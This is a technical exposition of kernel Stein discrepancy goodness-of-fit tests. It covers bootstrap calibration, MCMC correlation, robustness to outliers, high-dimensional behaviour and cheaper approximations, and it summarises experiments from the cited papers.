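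The reference for a sampler has to come from another sampler that can cross the gaps between modes, which may take more computation than the run under test. Agreement between the two is also weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may have missed the same mode.

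## Testing whether a sample came from the model

Either a reference sample or a hypothesis test can be used to judge whether a KSD is too large. The test needs only the score, but its threshold is hard to set because it depends on the KSD values that samples from P usually produce, and no samples from P are available.

### A test by hand

Take the target N(0,1) and the base kernel 1 + xy again, with Stein kernel xy + (x² − 1)(y² − 1). A test with this kernel would be poor in practice because it checks only the mean and the average square, but its null distribution is simple enough to calculate. Suppose 100 sample points have mean 0.4, average square 1.1 and average fourth power 3.6.

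1. *Compute the statistic.* The Stein kernel summed over all pairs is 100² × (0.4² + 0.1²) = 1,700. The pairs of a point with itself account for 100 × (1.1 + 2.4) = 350 of this, because the average of (x² − 1)² is 3.6 − 2.2 + 1 = 2.4. The U-statistic, which leaves those pairs out, is U = 1,350/9,900 = 0.136, so nU = 13.6.
2. *Find its null distribution.* For draws from the target, √n times the sample mean is approximately standard normal. The average square minus 1, also multiplied by √n, is approximately normal with variance 2, and the two are uncorrelated. The average over all pairs, multiplied by n, therefore behaves like Z₁² + 2Z₂², where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Leaving out the diagonal subtracts about 3, which gives (Z₁² − 1) + 2(Z₂² − 1).
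3. *Compare.* This distribution exceeds 6.3 about 5 percent of the time.
4. *Decide.* Since 13.6 is greater than 6.3, the test rejects at the 5 percent level. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this large under the null hypothesis, is about 0.006.

### The null distribution

The same argument works for other kernels, with more terms. Under suitable conditions, the Stein kernel has an expansion

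k_p(x, y) = Σⱼ cⱼ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(y),

where the functions φⱼ have variance 1 under P and are uncorrelated with each other. By Stein's identity, they also have mean zero under P. In the example, φ₁(x) = x with c₁ = 1, and φ₂(x) = (x² − 1)/√2 with c₂ = 2. Substituting the expansion into the V-statistic, which keeps the diagonal, gives

nV = Σⱼ cⱼ (φⱼ(x₁) + … + φⱼ(xₙ))² / n.

By the central limit theorem, each squared term tends to the square of a standard normal variable, which has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The average of the diagonal entries tends to Σ cⱼ, so removing them centres each term:

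nU → Σⱼ cⱼ (Zⱼ² − 1).

Liu, Lee and Jordan prove this when the average of k_p(x, x′)² is finite. The limit has mean zero and is skewed to the right. In the example it cannot fall below −3.

The test multiplies U by n, rather than the usual √n. Under the null hypothesis, the average of k_p(x, X) over X from P is zero for every x, which removes the fluctuations of order 1/√n and leaves only those of order 1/n. Statisticians call such a statistic degenerate. If Q differs from P in a way the KSD detects, U converges to the squared KSD, which is positive, and nU grows in proportion to n. The threshold stays fixed, so the test is consistent against such Q.

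The weights cⱼ depend on the target and the kernel, and calculating them requires averages under P. The Gaussian and IMQ kernels give infinitely many weights. The usual solution is to approximate the null distribution with a bootstrap, which perturbs the observed sample many times and recomputes the statistic each time.

### Two bootstraps that work

The ordinary bootstrap draws n points from the sample with replacement and recomputes the statistic. It fails here because the resampled points keep the sample's own discrepancy. In the example, the resampled values of nU would average about 13.4, so the observed 13.6 would look typical. The resampled values vary around the observed value, but the test requires a distribution centred on zero.

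Liu, Lee and Jordan subtract the average weight. Let Nᵢ be the number of times that point i appears in the resample. The bootstrap statistic is

nU\* = n Σ_{i≠j} (Nᵢ/n − 1/n)(Nⱼ/n − 1/n) k_p(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The counts follow a multinomial distribution, which gives the method its name. The centred weights sum to zero, which cancels the sample's own discrepancy. In the example, the average of nU\* is about −0.1. The test rejects at the 5 percent level if fewer than 5 percent of the bootstrap values exceed nU. Each bootstrap value uses the same n × n matrix of Stein kernel values with new weights, so the matrix needs calculating only once.

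The wild bootstrap of Chwialkowski and colleagues multiplies each point by a random sign Wᵢ, either +1 or −1, and keeps the diagonal:

nB = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢ Wⱼ k_p(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Random signs make each sum of φⱼ average zero whatever the sample's discrepancy, while preserving its typical size under the null hypothesis.

### Samples from a Markov chain

Successive states of an MCMC run resemble each other, so their averages fluctuate more than those of independent draws. If the correlation between states u steps apart is 0.8ᵘ, the variance of the sample mean is about nine times as large as it would be for independent draws. A test that ignores this correlation will often reject a sampler that is working correctly.

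The remedy is to make the signs correlated too. Chwialkowski and colleagues start with W₁ = 1 and flip the sign at each step with a small probability a, so the sign stays the same for long runs. The product of two signs u steps apart then averages (1 − 2a)ᵘ. With a = 0.02, the bootstrap reproduces about a 7.6-fold increase in the variance of the mean, compared with the true ninefold increase. With independent signs (a = 0.5), it reproduces none of the increase. In theory, a must tend to zero and na to infinity as n grows, and the chain must have settled into its long-run distribution, with correlations that fade quickly enough.

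Gao and Arias-Castro ran this comparison on 400 correlated points, each distributed exactly as the target, a two-dimensional standard normal. The statistic nV was 12.9, compared with an average of 4 for independent draws. The bootstrap with independent signs wrongly rejected the target, with a p-value of 0.0003. With a = 0.02, the p-value was 0.396 and the test did not reject.

The same problem affects MMD tests. In *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014) used these tests to compare samples of 500 points from the same two-dimensional normal distribution. When both samples came from a Gibbs sampler, which updates one coordinate at a time, a standard permutation test at the 5 percent level rejected 68 percent of the time. The best version of the wild bootstrap rejected 6 percent of the time, and two other versions rejected about 10 percent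 of the time.

Correlated signs also reduce the test's power. Chwialkowski and colleagues tested 1,400 correlated draws from Student's t distributions against a standard normal, and repeated each test 100 times. With a = 0.5, the p-values were too small even when the draws came from the normal. Their paper calls this test "too conservative", but a test that rejects too often is usually called liberal. With a = 0.02, the p-values were correct under the null hypothesis, but the test had trouble detecting a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Keeping every twentieth draw and setting a = 0.1 restored much of the power. They recommend thinning a chain until the correlation between neighbours is below 0.5, then choosing some k below 10, setting a = 0.1/k and using at least 500 × k points. In high dimensions, they recommend at least 100 points per dimension.

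### The experiments of 2016

Liu, Lee and Jordan compared their test with alternatives on two models. In each of 1,000 trials, the model under test was equally likely to be the true one or a version with random errors in its parameters. The error rate counted both false alarms and missed errors. All tests used a 5 percent significance level, and the KSD test used a Gaussian kernel with the median distance as its length-scale.

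The first model was a one-dimensional mixture of five unit-variance Gaussians with equal weights and centres drawn at random between 0 and 10. The researchers perturbed the means, the variances or the weights. With 100 points, the KSD test matched or beat the chi-squared, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests, as well as an MMD test that used 1,000 exact draws from the model. Only a likelihood-ratio test did better, and it served as an oracle because it used both exact densities and only had to distinguish between them. The KSD test could detect the changed weights, even though it can miss wrong proportions between well-separated modes, because components this close together usually overlap.

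The second model was a restricted Boltzmann machine, in which hidden binary units determine the distribution of the visible variables. This one had 50 visible variables and 10 hidden units. Its score has a simple formula,

s_p(x) = b − x + B tanh(Bᵀx + c),

where B, b and c are the parameters. Its normalising constant is usually intractable, but ten binary units have only 1,024 configurations, so the researchers could add them all up, evaluate the exact likelihood and draw exact samples. They perturbed B and again used 100 points. The likelihood-ratio oracle was best and the KSD test came second. The MMD test approached the KSD test when it had enough exact draws. When its draws came from a Gibbs sampler, as they would have to for a larger model, it could not tell the correct model from the perturbed ones, because the sampler's output did not represent the model. A standard approximation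 of the likelihood, annealed importance sampling, separated the two cases less clearly than the KSD and had an unknown error, so the researchers did not base a test on it. A cheaper KSD test that uses each point in only one pair was generally much worse than the full version.

In one experiment by Chwialkowski and colleagues, the KSD test did worse than an older normality test that is essentially an MMD. They drew points from a d-dimensional standard normal, added a random number between 0 and 1 to one coordinate, and tested whether the result was standard normal. With 1,000 points in 15 dimensions, the older test always rejected and the KSD test rejected 77 percent of the time. In 25 dimensions, the older test rejected 62 percent of the time and the KSD test 5 percent, which is its false-alarm rate. The MMD is the better choice when its averages under the target have a closed form, as they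 do here.

One experiment tested a regression model of solar data on 41 held-out observations. The model assumed Gaussian noise, which clearly did not fit some of the data. In one split, the statistic fell in the upper tail of its null distribution, but over 100 random splits the p-value averaged about 0.1, too large to reject the model at the 5 percent level. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy gave similar p-values but needed 10,000 samples from the fitted model.

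Another experiment measured the bias of an approximate MCMC method that uses only part of the data to decide whether to accept each move. The researchers varied its error tolerance from 0.001 to 0.2 and computed 100 p-values at each setting, each from 500 thinned draws. The distribution of p-values indicated how high the tolerance could be before the bias became detectable at that sample size, which is more useful than a single yes-or-no result.

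The distribution of p-values also showed more than the accept-or-reject decisions in a density-estimation experiment. Under the null hypothesis, p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted a flexible density model to draws from a standard Gaussian and tested it on 500 new draws. With 500 training points the test very rarely rejected the model, and with 5,000 the p-values were uniform. A faster approximation of the model also passed nearly every test, but its p-values never became uniform, even with many features. The researchers attribute this to slight over-smoothing.

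### Testing several bandwidths at once

A test's power depends on the length-scale, or bandwidth, of its kernel. A narrow kernel detects fine errors and a wide one detects broad shifts, but the user rarely knows which to expect. Choosing the bandwidth on half of the data and testing on the other half leaves fewer points for the test. Trying ten bandwidths and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false-alarm rate.

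*Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019) gives a better solution to a related problem, testing whether two variables are independent. Its method runs a test for each bandwidth at a reduced level and rejects if any of them rejects. The level for bandwidth λ is u exp(−ω_λ), where the user fixes the numbers ω_λ in advance and u is the largest value that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α. With ten tests and α at 5 percent, the standard Bonferroni correction would run each test at the 0.5 percent level. This is stricter than necessary if the tests tend to reject the same samples, as tests with similar bandwidths do. If all ten always agreed, each could run at the full 5 percent.

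Schrab and colleagues (2022) apply this scheme to the KSD in *KSD Aggregated Goodness-of-fit Test* and call the result KSDAgg. They estimate both the threshold for each bandwidth and the common correction u from bootstrap samples, so every test uses all the data.

A test's separation rate describes how close to P an alternative can be, as n grows, while the test still detects every alternative of that kind with high probability. Consistency, by contrast, concerns one fixed alternative. For densities with s derivatives in d dimensions, with difference measured by root mean square, the best rate any test can achieve, called the minimax rate, is n^(−2s/(4s+d)). If s = 2, halving the smallest detectable difference takes about five times as many points in one dimension and about 23 times as many in ten.

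Schrab and colleagues prove that KSDAgg attains this rate up to a very slowly growing factor, for densities on a bounded region and models with a bounded score. Hagrass and colleagues (2025) show that the standard KSD test is not optimal for a different class of alternatives, where distance is measured by chi-squared divergence, and propose a modified test that is optimal. Liu and Briol (2024) point out in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* that these results assume the alternative has a density, so they do not cover a good sample with a few extreme points added.

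### Fitted parameters

The null distribution above assumes that the target is fixed in advance, but users often fit the model's parameters to the same data first. Suppose the model is a normal distribution whose mean and variance match the sample's. With the kernel 1 + xy, the KSD is then exactly zero for every sample, because this kernel checks only the mean and variance. With a threshold of 6.3, the test would never reject. With a richer kernel, fitting removes only part of the discrepancy, but the usual threshold is still too high.

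Gao and Arias-Castro require the user to estimate the parameters from independent data, which in practice means splitting the sample. *Composite goodness-of-fit test with the Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2025) instead develops a bootstrap that accounts for the estimation. The length-scale is usually set from the median distance between points, but this makes the kernel depend on the data and could change the null distribution further. The paper therefore fixes the length-scale in advance, after choosing it to maximise power on a separate artificial dataset.

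### Repeated testing

Similar care is necessary when data arrive gradually and the user tests repeatedly. Five equally spaced looks with a standard 5 percent test for a mean raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14 percent. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2024) avoid this in *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* by treating the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and, after seeing t − 1 points, multiplies it by

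1 + λ g(xₜ), where g(x) is proportional to the average of k_p(xᵢ, x) over the earlier points.

If the points come from P, g averages zero and the wealth does not tend to grow. If the wealth can never become negative, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, so the tester can stop and reject as soon as it does. If the points come from another distribution, g is positive on average at new points and the wealth grows.

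The factor 1 + λg(xₜ) must not be negative, so g needs a lower bound. Although k_p(x, x) is usually unbounded, k_p(xᵢ, x) is often bounded when xᵢ is fixed. For example, with the N(0,1) target and the IMQ kernel used earlier, k_p(0, x) never falls below about −0.58.

### With enough data, every model fails

A rejection indicates that the sample probably did not come from exactly the target, but not how large the error is. The statistic nU is roughly n times the squared KSD, so with enough points it exceeds the threshold for any error that makes the KSD nonzero, however small. In the example with the kernel 1 + xy, if the true distribution is N(0.01, 1), the mean is off by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which would matter in few applications. The test still rejects a little under half the time with 63,000 points and almost always with 250,000.

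No model of a real dataset is exactly right, so the test will reject every candidate if the sample is large enough. Similarly, whether the test rejects a sampler with a small bias depends mainly on how long the sampler ran. The KSD is therefore worth reporting alongside the p-value, because it does not grow with n. The witness function shows where the sample and the target disagree.

### How a few outliers cause a rejection

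Errors in the tails count especially heavily because k_p(x, x) is usually unbounded. For the N(0,1) target, it is x² + 1. In a sample of 1,000 points, five points at x = 20 add 25 × 401/1,000 ≈ 10 to nV, which averages 2 when the sample comes from the target.

Outliers raise the bootstrap values as well as the test statistic, because the bootstrap reuses them. A single extreme point cannot cause a rejection by itself, because when it dominates the statistic, the multinomial bootstrap gives a value at least as large about 63 percent of the time. It can, however, hide a smaller error elsewhere by raising the threshold. If five points at the same distant location dominate the statistic, the bootstrap gives a value at least as large less than 4 percent of the time, so the test rejects at the 5 percent level. Five points can do this in a sample of any substantial size if they are far enough away,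 even if the sample also contains a million perfect draws from the model.

Liu and Briol prove a general version in Huber's contamination model, where a fraction ε of the points come from an arbitrary distribution. Suppose the score is unbounded, the kernel depends only on x − y, and both satisfy mild conditions. Then the worst-case probability of rejection tends to one as the sample size n grows, even if ε shrinks to zero, as long as the expected number of outliers, nε, grows without limit.

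One solution is to bound the Stein kernel with a tilting function w, as Barp and colleagues do by replacing k(x, y) with w(x) k(x, y) w(y). For a Gaussian target, w(x) = (1 + ‖x‖²)^(−1/2) is enough to bound it. Liu and Briol prove that outliers have a negligible effect on the test's decisions if the fraction of outliers, ε, shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the sample size. For 10,000 points, this means far fewer than 100 outliers. The tilted test still rejects samples with a fixed fraction of outliers, such as 1 percent, once n is large enough.

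### Testing whether the error is small

A test that tolerates a fixed fraction of outliers needs a different null hypothesis. Liu and Briol test whether KSD(Q, P) ≤ θ, where θ is the largest acceptable discrepancy. They subtract θ from the sample's KSD and compare the result with the square root of the usual bootstrap threshold for V, which takes almost no extra computation. This works because, by the triangle inequality, the sample's KSD is at most the KSD of Q plus the distance between the sample and Q, and the bootstrap estimates how large that distance usually is.

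The fraction of outliers the test should tolerate determines θ. If a fraction ε of the distribution is contamination R and the rest is P, its KSD is ε times the KSD of R. The KSD of R is at most √τ, where τ is the largest value of k_p(x, x), so θ = ε√τ is large enough for any contamination of that size. With the N(0,1) target, the IMQ kernel and the weight w above, τ is about 1.63, so tolerating 5 percent of outliers requires θ ≈ 0.064.

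However, the test also tolerates every other error with a KSD below θ. In this example, that includes shifting the whole distribution by up to about 0.09 standard deviations. Collecting more data does not help the test detect such shifts, because the null hypothesis now includes them. This tolerance may be too broad for a user who cares about small shifts but not about outliers.

Failing to reject is not evidence of a good fit, so *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) reverses the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the KSD is at least θ, so a rejection is evidence that the sample's distribution is close to the target. One version of the test uses a normal approximation. It is more powerful, but it wrongly rejects too often when θ is small, because the distribution of the statistic is then far from normal. The other version adds the bootstrap threshold to the sample's KSD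 and rejects only if the total is below θ. It controls errors better but needs more data.

With the kernel 1 + xy and 10,000 perfect draws, the KSD is typically about 0.017 and the threshold about 0.030. The bootstrap version can then usually establish closeness within a margin of 0.06, but not 0.03. Liu and Gandy also propose setting θ to the smallest margin that gives the test a chosen power. This margin reflects the test's precision with the given sample, which may differ from the error acceptable in an application.

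A test of closeness in KSD also has the KSD's weaknesses. For example, a sample that misses one of two distant modes would pass it for any practical margin.

### Weighting by the density

Eguchi (2025), in *Robust inference using density-powered Stein operators*, reduces the influence of outliers by using the target's own density as a weight. The operator is

p(x)^γ ((γ + 1) s_p(x)·g(x) + ∇·g(x)), with γ ≥ 0.

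This equals the Langevin operator applied to p^γ g, so its average under P is still zero. The discrepancy is an ordinary KSD with the tilted base kernel p(x)^γ k(x, y) p(y)^γ. The test works with an unnormalised density because the missing constant scales the statistic and its bootstrap values by the same factor.

Eguchi tested whether the method could detect a shift in most of the data despite outliers. The target was a two-dimensional standard normal, and each sample had 200 points, about 10 percent of them outliers from a normal distribution centred at (5, 5). Eguchi shifted the other points by δ in both coordinates. The table gives the fraction of 500 trials in which each test rejected at the 5 percent level.

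| Shift δ | Ordinary KSD | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.160 | 0.224 |
| 0.4 | 0.058 | 0.552 | 0.710 |
| 0.6 | 0.050 | 0.906 | 0.978 |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The ordinary KSD never detected the shift, because the outliers dominated the statistic. At the centre of the outliers, the weight for γ = 0.3 is about 0.0006 of its value at the target's peak, so the outliers had almost no effect on the weighted tests. However, Eguchi calibrated all the tests on simulated data with the same contamination, which a user would not normally know. The experiment therefore supports using the method to detect a shift in the bulk of the data when the type of contamination is known, but not as a general way to ignore outliers.

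The weighting makes the test less sensitive wherever the target's density is low, as Eguchi acknowledges. This makes it harder to detect a mode that the sample has and the target lacks, which is one of the errors that the ordinary KSD detects best. For the target N(5, 1) and a false mode at −5, the weight with γ = 0.3 is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of its peak value, so the false mode would have little effect on the test, just as outliers would.

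## High dimension and the cost of large samples

In high dimension, the points of a sample are all about equally far apart, so a kernel based on distance takes about the same value for every pair of distinct points. With large samples, summing over all pairs takes most of the computing time.

### Why distances concentrate

For two independent draws from N(0, I) in d dimensions, each coordinate adds an amount with mean 2 and variance 8 to their squared distance. The squared distance therefore has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). The ratio of standard deviation to mean is √(2/d), which is 100 percent in two dimensions and 14 percent in 100. The last three columns of this table give kernel values at the mean squared distance.

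| d | Squared distance, mean ± standard deviation | Gaussian, ℓ = 1 | Gaussian, ℓ² = 2d | IMQ, c = 1, β = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 ± 4 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 20 ± 9 | 0.00005 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 50 ± 14 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 200 ± 28 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.61 | 0.07 |

As the dimension grows with ℓ = 1, the Gaussian kernel soon becomes negligible for every pair of distinct points. Only the terms pairing a point with itself still contribute, so the squared KSD of n points is roughly the average of ‖s_p(x)‖² + d, divided by n. This value depends on the lengths of the scores but not on how the points are arranged. The light-tailed kernels failed in the same way on points that an adversary had spread out, but here even perfect draws from the target are that far apart.

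The median rule avoids this collapse by setting ℓ to the median distance between points, which is about √(2d) for this target. In one experiment, Gorham and Mackey divide the squared distance by its median, without the factor of 2, which gives a typical kernel value of 0.37 instead of 0.61.

The rule has a drawback too, because it makes the kernel almost constant. In 100 dimensions, most pairs of points have kernel values between 0.57 and 0.65. Expanding the exponential shows that, for points at a typical distance from the origin, the kernel is close to a multiple of 1 + x·y/ℓ², where ℓ² grows with d. This is nearly the kernel 1 + xy of the earlier examples, with a small weight on the second term. The KSD then responds mainly to errors in the mean, less to errors in the covariance, and hardly at all to errors in the shape of the distribution.

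### A shift in one coordinate

Gorham and Mackey repeated the shifted-coordinate experiment of Chwialkowski and colleagues, using 500 points and adding an IMQ kernel. The first three rows below give the fraction of 400 simulations in which each test rejected. The normality test is the MMD-type test of Baringhaus and Henze.

| | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 15 | d = 20 | d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
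| Normality test | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| KSD, Gaussian kernel | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| KSD, IMQ kernel | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, Gaussian with ℓ = 1 | 28 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The last row is a calculation that helps to explain the others. The signal is the mean of the statistic nU. Because the shift has mean 0.5, this is about 500 × 0.25 times the average kernel value, which is 3^(−d/2) for a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1. The noise is the standard deviation of nU under the null hypothesis. *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Gogolashvili, 2026) gives an exact formula for it. Both shrink exponentially with dimension, but the signal shrinks faster. The ratio of signal to noise falls below 1 at about 15 dimensions, where the power of the Gaussian test drops sharply.

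For the IMQ kernel, the same ratio is still about 18 at d = 25, but a Gaussian kernel with ℓ² = 50, close to the median rule, would reach about 17. The length-scale therefore accounts for most of the difference in this experiment, and the result is weak evidence that slowly decaying kernels are generally better at detecting errors. It does not bear on their advantage in controlling convergence.

The IMQ result also covers only one kind of error. For a shift in one coordinate, the ratio is roughly 125/√(2d), so it would fall to 2.8 at about 1,000 dimensions. The sample only needs to grow like √d to compensate. Errors of shape are harder to detect, for the reason given above. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the normality test had a power of 0.29 at d = 20 in the original run with 500 points, about half the value in the repeat. The Gaussian KSD had a power of 0.05 in the original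 run.

### How accurately the KSD can be estimated

Cribeiro-Ramallo, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *The Minimax Lower Bound of Kernel Stein Discrepancy Estimation*, prove that the minimax error for estimating the KSD, which is the worst-case error of the best possible estimator, cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/2). The V-statistic already achieves that rate when large values of the Stein kernel are rare enough, so a better estimator could not improve the worst-case rate.

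The proof compares two sources of data, N(0, I) and the same distribution shifted by 1/√n along one axis. No test can reliably tell them apart from n draws. But if the target is N(0, I), the first has a KSD of zero and the second has a KSD of a constant divided by √n. Any estimator must therefore be wrong by at least half that difference in one of the two cases.

For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), the paper gives the constant in the bound as (4γ + 1)^(−d/4)/2, which decreases exponentially with the dimension d. With γ = 1/2, it falls from 0.38 in one dimension to 0.0005 in 25. The paper instead describes the constant as increasing exponentially and infers that estimation may become exponentially harder. Because the bound becomes weaker in high dimension, it does not establish that the absolute error grows. Estimation is difficult because the KSD being estimated shrinks as well.

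Gogolashvili sharpens the picture by fixing the target and allowing only the sample's distribution to vary. His answer depends on the weights cⱼ in the null distribution of the KSD test. Their sum is the *trace*, which equals the average of k_p(x, x) under the target. The square root of the sum of their squares is the *Hilbert–Schmidt norm*. When the sample comes from the target, the typical size of each estimate is

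- √(trace/n) for the V-statistic, and
- √(Hilbert–Schmidt norm/n), up to a constant, for the square root of the U-statistic, with negative values set to zero.

Provably, no estimator improves on the U-statistic's error scale by more than a constant factor over a broad class of distributions. The V-statistic's scale is much larger when many weights have similar sizes. For an N(0, I) target in 25 dimensions, with 1,000 points and a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1, the V-statistic's scale is 0.22 and the U-statistic's is 0.0008. With ℓ² = 50, the V-statistic's scale is only about 3 times the U-statistic's. In a simulation with 40 points and ℓ = 1, the V-statistic's error rose with dimension while the U-statistic's error fell.

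Gogolashvili recommends the U-statistic for checking samplers, especially in high dimension, but his theorems assume independent draws, and draws from a Markov chain are generally dependent. Using the U-statistic also matters less in a test with random signs, because the pairs of a point with itself add the same amount to the statistic and to every bootstrap value. Its smaller error does not make up for a badly scaled kernel either. In the 25-dimensional example, shifting the whole sample by half a standard deviation gives a KSD of 0.0005, which is below the noise of even the best estimator.

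### Comparing one-dimensional projections

Projections can keep distances informative. If g is a direction of length one, the projections x·g and y·g of two standard normal draws differ by about √2 in any dimension. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Gong, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) builds a discrepancy from such projections.

They use two directions, r and g. The test field points along r everywhere, and its strength f(x·g) depends only on the position along g. The Langevin operator turns this field into

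(r·s_p(x)) f(x·g) + (r·g) f′(x·g),

which still averages zero under the target. The score keeps its full dependence on x, so projecting does not require the target's marginal distributions, which usually involve intractable integrals. The function f has a one-dimensional input, so a one-dimensional kernel gives the best f in closed form.

A single pair of directions can miss an error in other directions. Gong and colleagues therefore let r run through the d coordinate axes, or another set of perpendicular directions, find the best g for each r, and add the resulting squared discrepancies. They prove, under regularity conditions, that the total is zero only if Q = P. Another version also searches for the best r and uses only that one, which avoids adding noise from irrelevant directions. In the experiment with the shifted coordinate, the ideal choice is to set both r and g to the first axis.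 The signal-to-noise ratio would then be about 48 in any dimension, if the search finds this axis.

Gong and colleagues tested standard normal targets against Laplace samples with matching means and variances, Student's t samples, and samples with the wrong variance in one coordinate. The sliced test rejected almost always as the dimension rose, while the other methods, including a KSD with a Gaussian kernel, an MMD and several faster Stein discrepancies, lost power. One of these fast discrepancies used an IMQ kernel, and its loss of power suggests that the IMQ kernel's perfect results in the earlier table do not extend to errors of shape, although the experiments did not include the full IMQ KSD. On a restricted Boltzmann machine with 50 visible variables and a small perturbation of its weights, the version of the sliced test that optimises r rejected 96 percent of the time, and every other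 method rejected less than half of the time.

The weak point of slicing is the search for good directions. There is usually no formula for the best ones, so Gong and colleagues find them by gradient ascent from a random start, and they suspect that this search had trouble in high dimension when the training set was small. *Active Slices for Sliced Stein Discrepancy* (2021) also ties the validity of the method to using the directions along which the distributions differ most. A user has to find the directions on separate data, since tuning them on the tested sample would raise the false-alarm rate. Slicing also does not help with isolated modes, because the operator is still the Langevin operator.

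### The cost of the full calculation

The plain estimator needs n scores and about n²/2 distinct values of the Stein kernel, each of which takes time proportional to d to compute. A bootstrap with B replications then reweights the whole n × n matrix B times. For 50,000 points, the matrix occupies 20 gigabytes in double precision, and 1,000 replications need 2.5 trillion multiplications.

Gorham and Mackey report that their longest KSD calculation with 1,000 points took 0.16 seconds on four processor cores. With 50,000 points in 51 dimensions, the longest took 400 seconds on 16 cores. At the same rate per pair, a million points would take about 44 hours. Computing the scores can take even longer than evaluating the pairs if each score requires a pass through a large dataset or a run of a physical simulation.

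The fastest option is a kernel for which the double sum factorises. With the kernel 1 + xy and a standard normal target, for example, the computing time is proportional to n. Huang and Niu (2025) point out in *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* that tests with such kernels can miss errors that richer kernels detect. The methods below are designed to keep a rich kernel.

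### Pairing the points

One can split the sample into n/2 separate pairs and average k_p over those pairs alone. The terms are independent, so their average is approximately normal and the test needs no bootstrap.

Under the null hypothesis, the variance of the estimate is Σ cⱼ² divided by the number of distinct pairs, whether or not the pairs share points. Pairing therefore gives the same precision per kernel evaluation as the full U-statistic, but it uses up the sample much faster. For example, when the data come from N(0.1, 1), the target is N(0, 1) and the kernel is 1 + xy, the full test rejects about half of the time with 620 points, which give 192,000 distinct pairs. The paired test needs about 265,000 points (133,000 pairs) for the same power. It uses about 30% fewer kernel evaluations but more than 400 times as many scores. This explains why Liu, Lee and Jordan found it generally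 much worse at a given sample size. The paired test makes sense only when drawing points and computing scores take almost no time.

### A few locations or a few frequencies

The finite-set Stein discrepancy (FSSD), which Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed in 2017, evaluates the test field ξ_Q at J locations and averages its squared length there. Each location requires one pass through the sample, so computing time grows in proportion to nJ. For the Gaussian kernel the field is analytic, meaning a power series describes it around every point. Unless an analytic function is zero everywhere, the set where it is zero has volume zero, so randomly drawn locations almost surely reveal any difference that the full KSD would reveal.

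"Reveal" here means only that the result is not exactly zero. For the sample {0, 0}, the test field is proportional to y/(1 + y²)^(3/2), so it is zero at y = 0 and reaches its greatest magnitude at y = 0.71. In high dimension most random locations are uninformative, and in experiments by Gong and colleagues FSSD lost power as dimension grew, even when an optimiser chose the locations.

Random Fourier features reduce the cost in a similar way but have a more serious flaw. For a standard normal target and a kernel that depends only on x − y, Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues show that

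KSD² = average over ω of ‖∇ψ(ω) + ω ψ(ω)‖²,

where ψ(ω) is the average of exp(iω·x) under Q, provided Q has finite second moments. The kernel determines how to draw the frequencies ω. For the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1, they come from N(0, I). Random Fourier features replace the average over all frequencies with an average over J of them.

The function ψ need not be analytic, so it can be exactly zero over a wide range. For example, the one-dimensional density proportional to (sin(x/400)/(x/400))⁴ has a ψ that is zero for every |ω| above 0.01. Its standard deviation is about 346, whereas the target's is 1. Ten random frequencies all have |ω| above 0.01 with 92 percent probability. The approximate discrepancy is then exactly zero, and a test based on it has no power however large the sample. The full KSD is positive because its average includes the lowest frequencies.

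Huggins and Mackey's random feature Stein discrepancies, from 2018, allow features other than waves and use importance sampling, drawing the features from a convenient distribution and reweighting them. The result depends on both the feature function and that distribution, which Liu and colleagues treat as separate choices in their 2026 monograph. Gong and colleagues tried two versions of these discrepancies in their null experiment, and one of them was the only method that missed the intended false-alarm rate.

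### Landmark points

The Nyström method keeps all n points but represents them through a small random subset of m landmarks. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Draw m landmarks from the sample, with replacement.
2. For each landmark, average k_p between it and all n points. Call the resulting list of m numbers b.
3. Compute the m × m matrix K of Stein kernel values between landmarks.
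4. Report bᵀK⁻b as the squared KSD, where K⁻ is the inverse of K, or its standard substitute if K has no inverse.

This estimator finds the weighted combination of the landmarks' functions ξ_x that lies closest to the sample average ξ_Q, and measures the length of that combination. With n points and m landmarks, it takes on the order of mn + m³ operations. For 50,000 points and 224 landmarks, that is about 22 million operations instead of 2.5 billion. The estimator still converges at the rate n^(−1/2) if large values of the Stein kernel are rare, the weights cⱼ fall quickly enough, and m is large enough given how quickly they fall.

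Narrow kernels in high dimension violate the condition on the weights. Since the Nyström method measures a projection, its result can never exceed the V-statistic. If distinct points are almost unrelated under the kernel, it retains only about m/n of the squared V-statistic, which is less than half a percent in this example. A small Nyström value might then be due to too few landmarks, and so be weak evidence that the sample fits the model.

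### Scores from part of the data

None of these methods makes each score faster to compute. For a Bayesian posterior, the score is a sum with one term per observation, so 10,000 observations require 10,000 gradients at every sample point. Stochastic Stein discrepancies estimate the sum from a random batch of terms, scaled up to compensate. Liu and colleagues discuss convergence detection and convergence control for these discrepancies.

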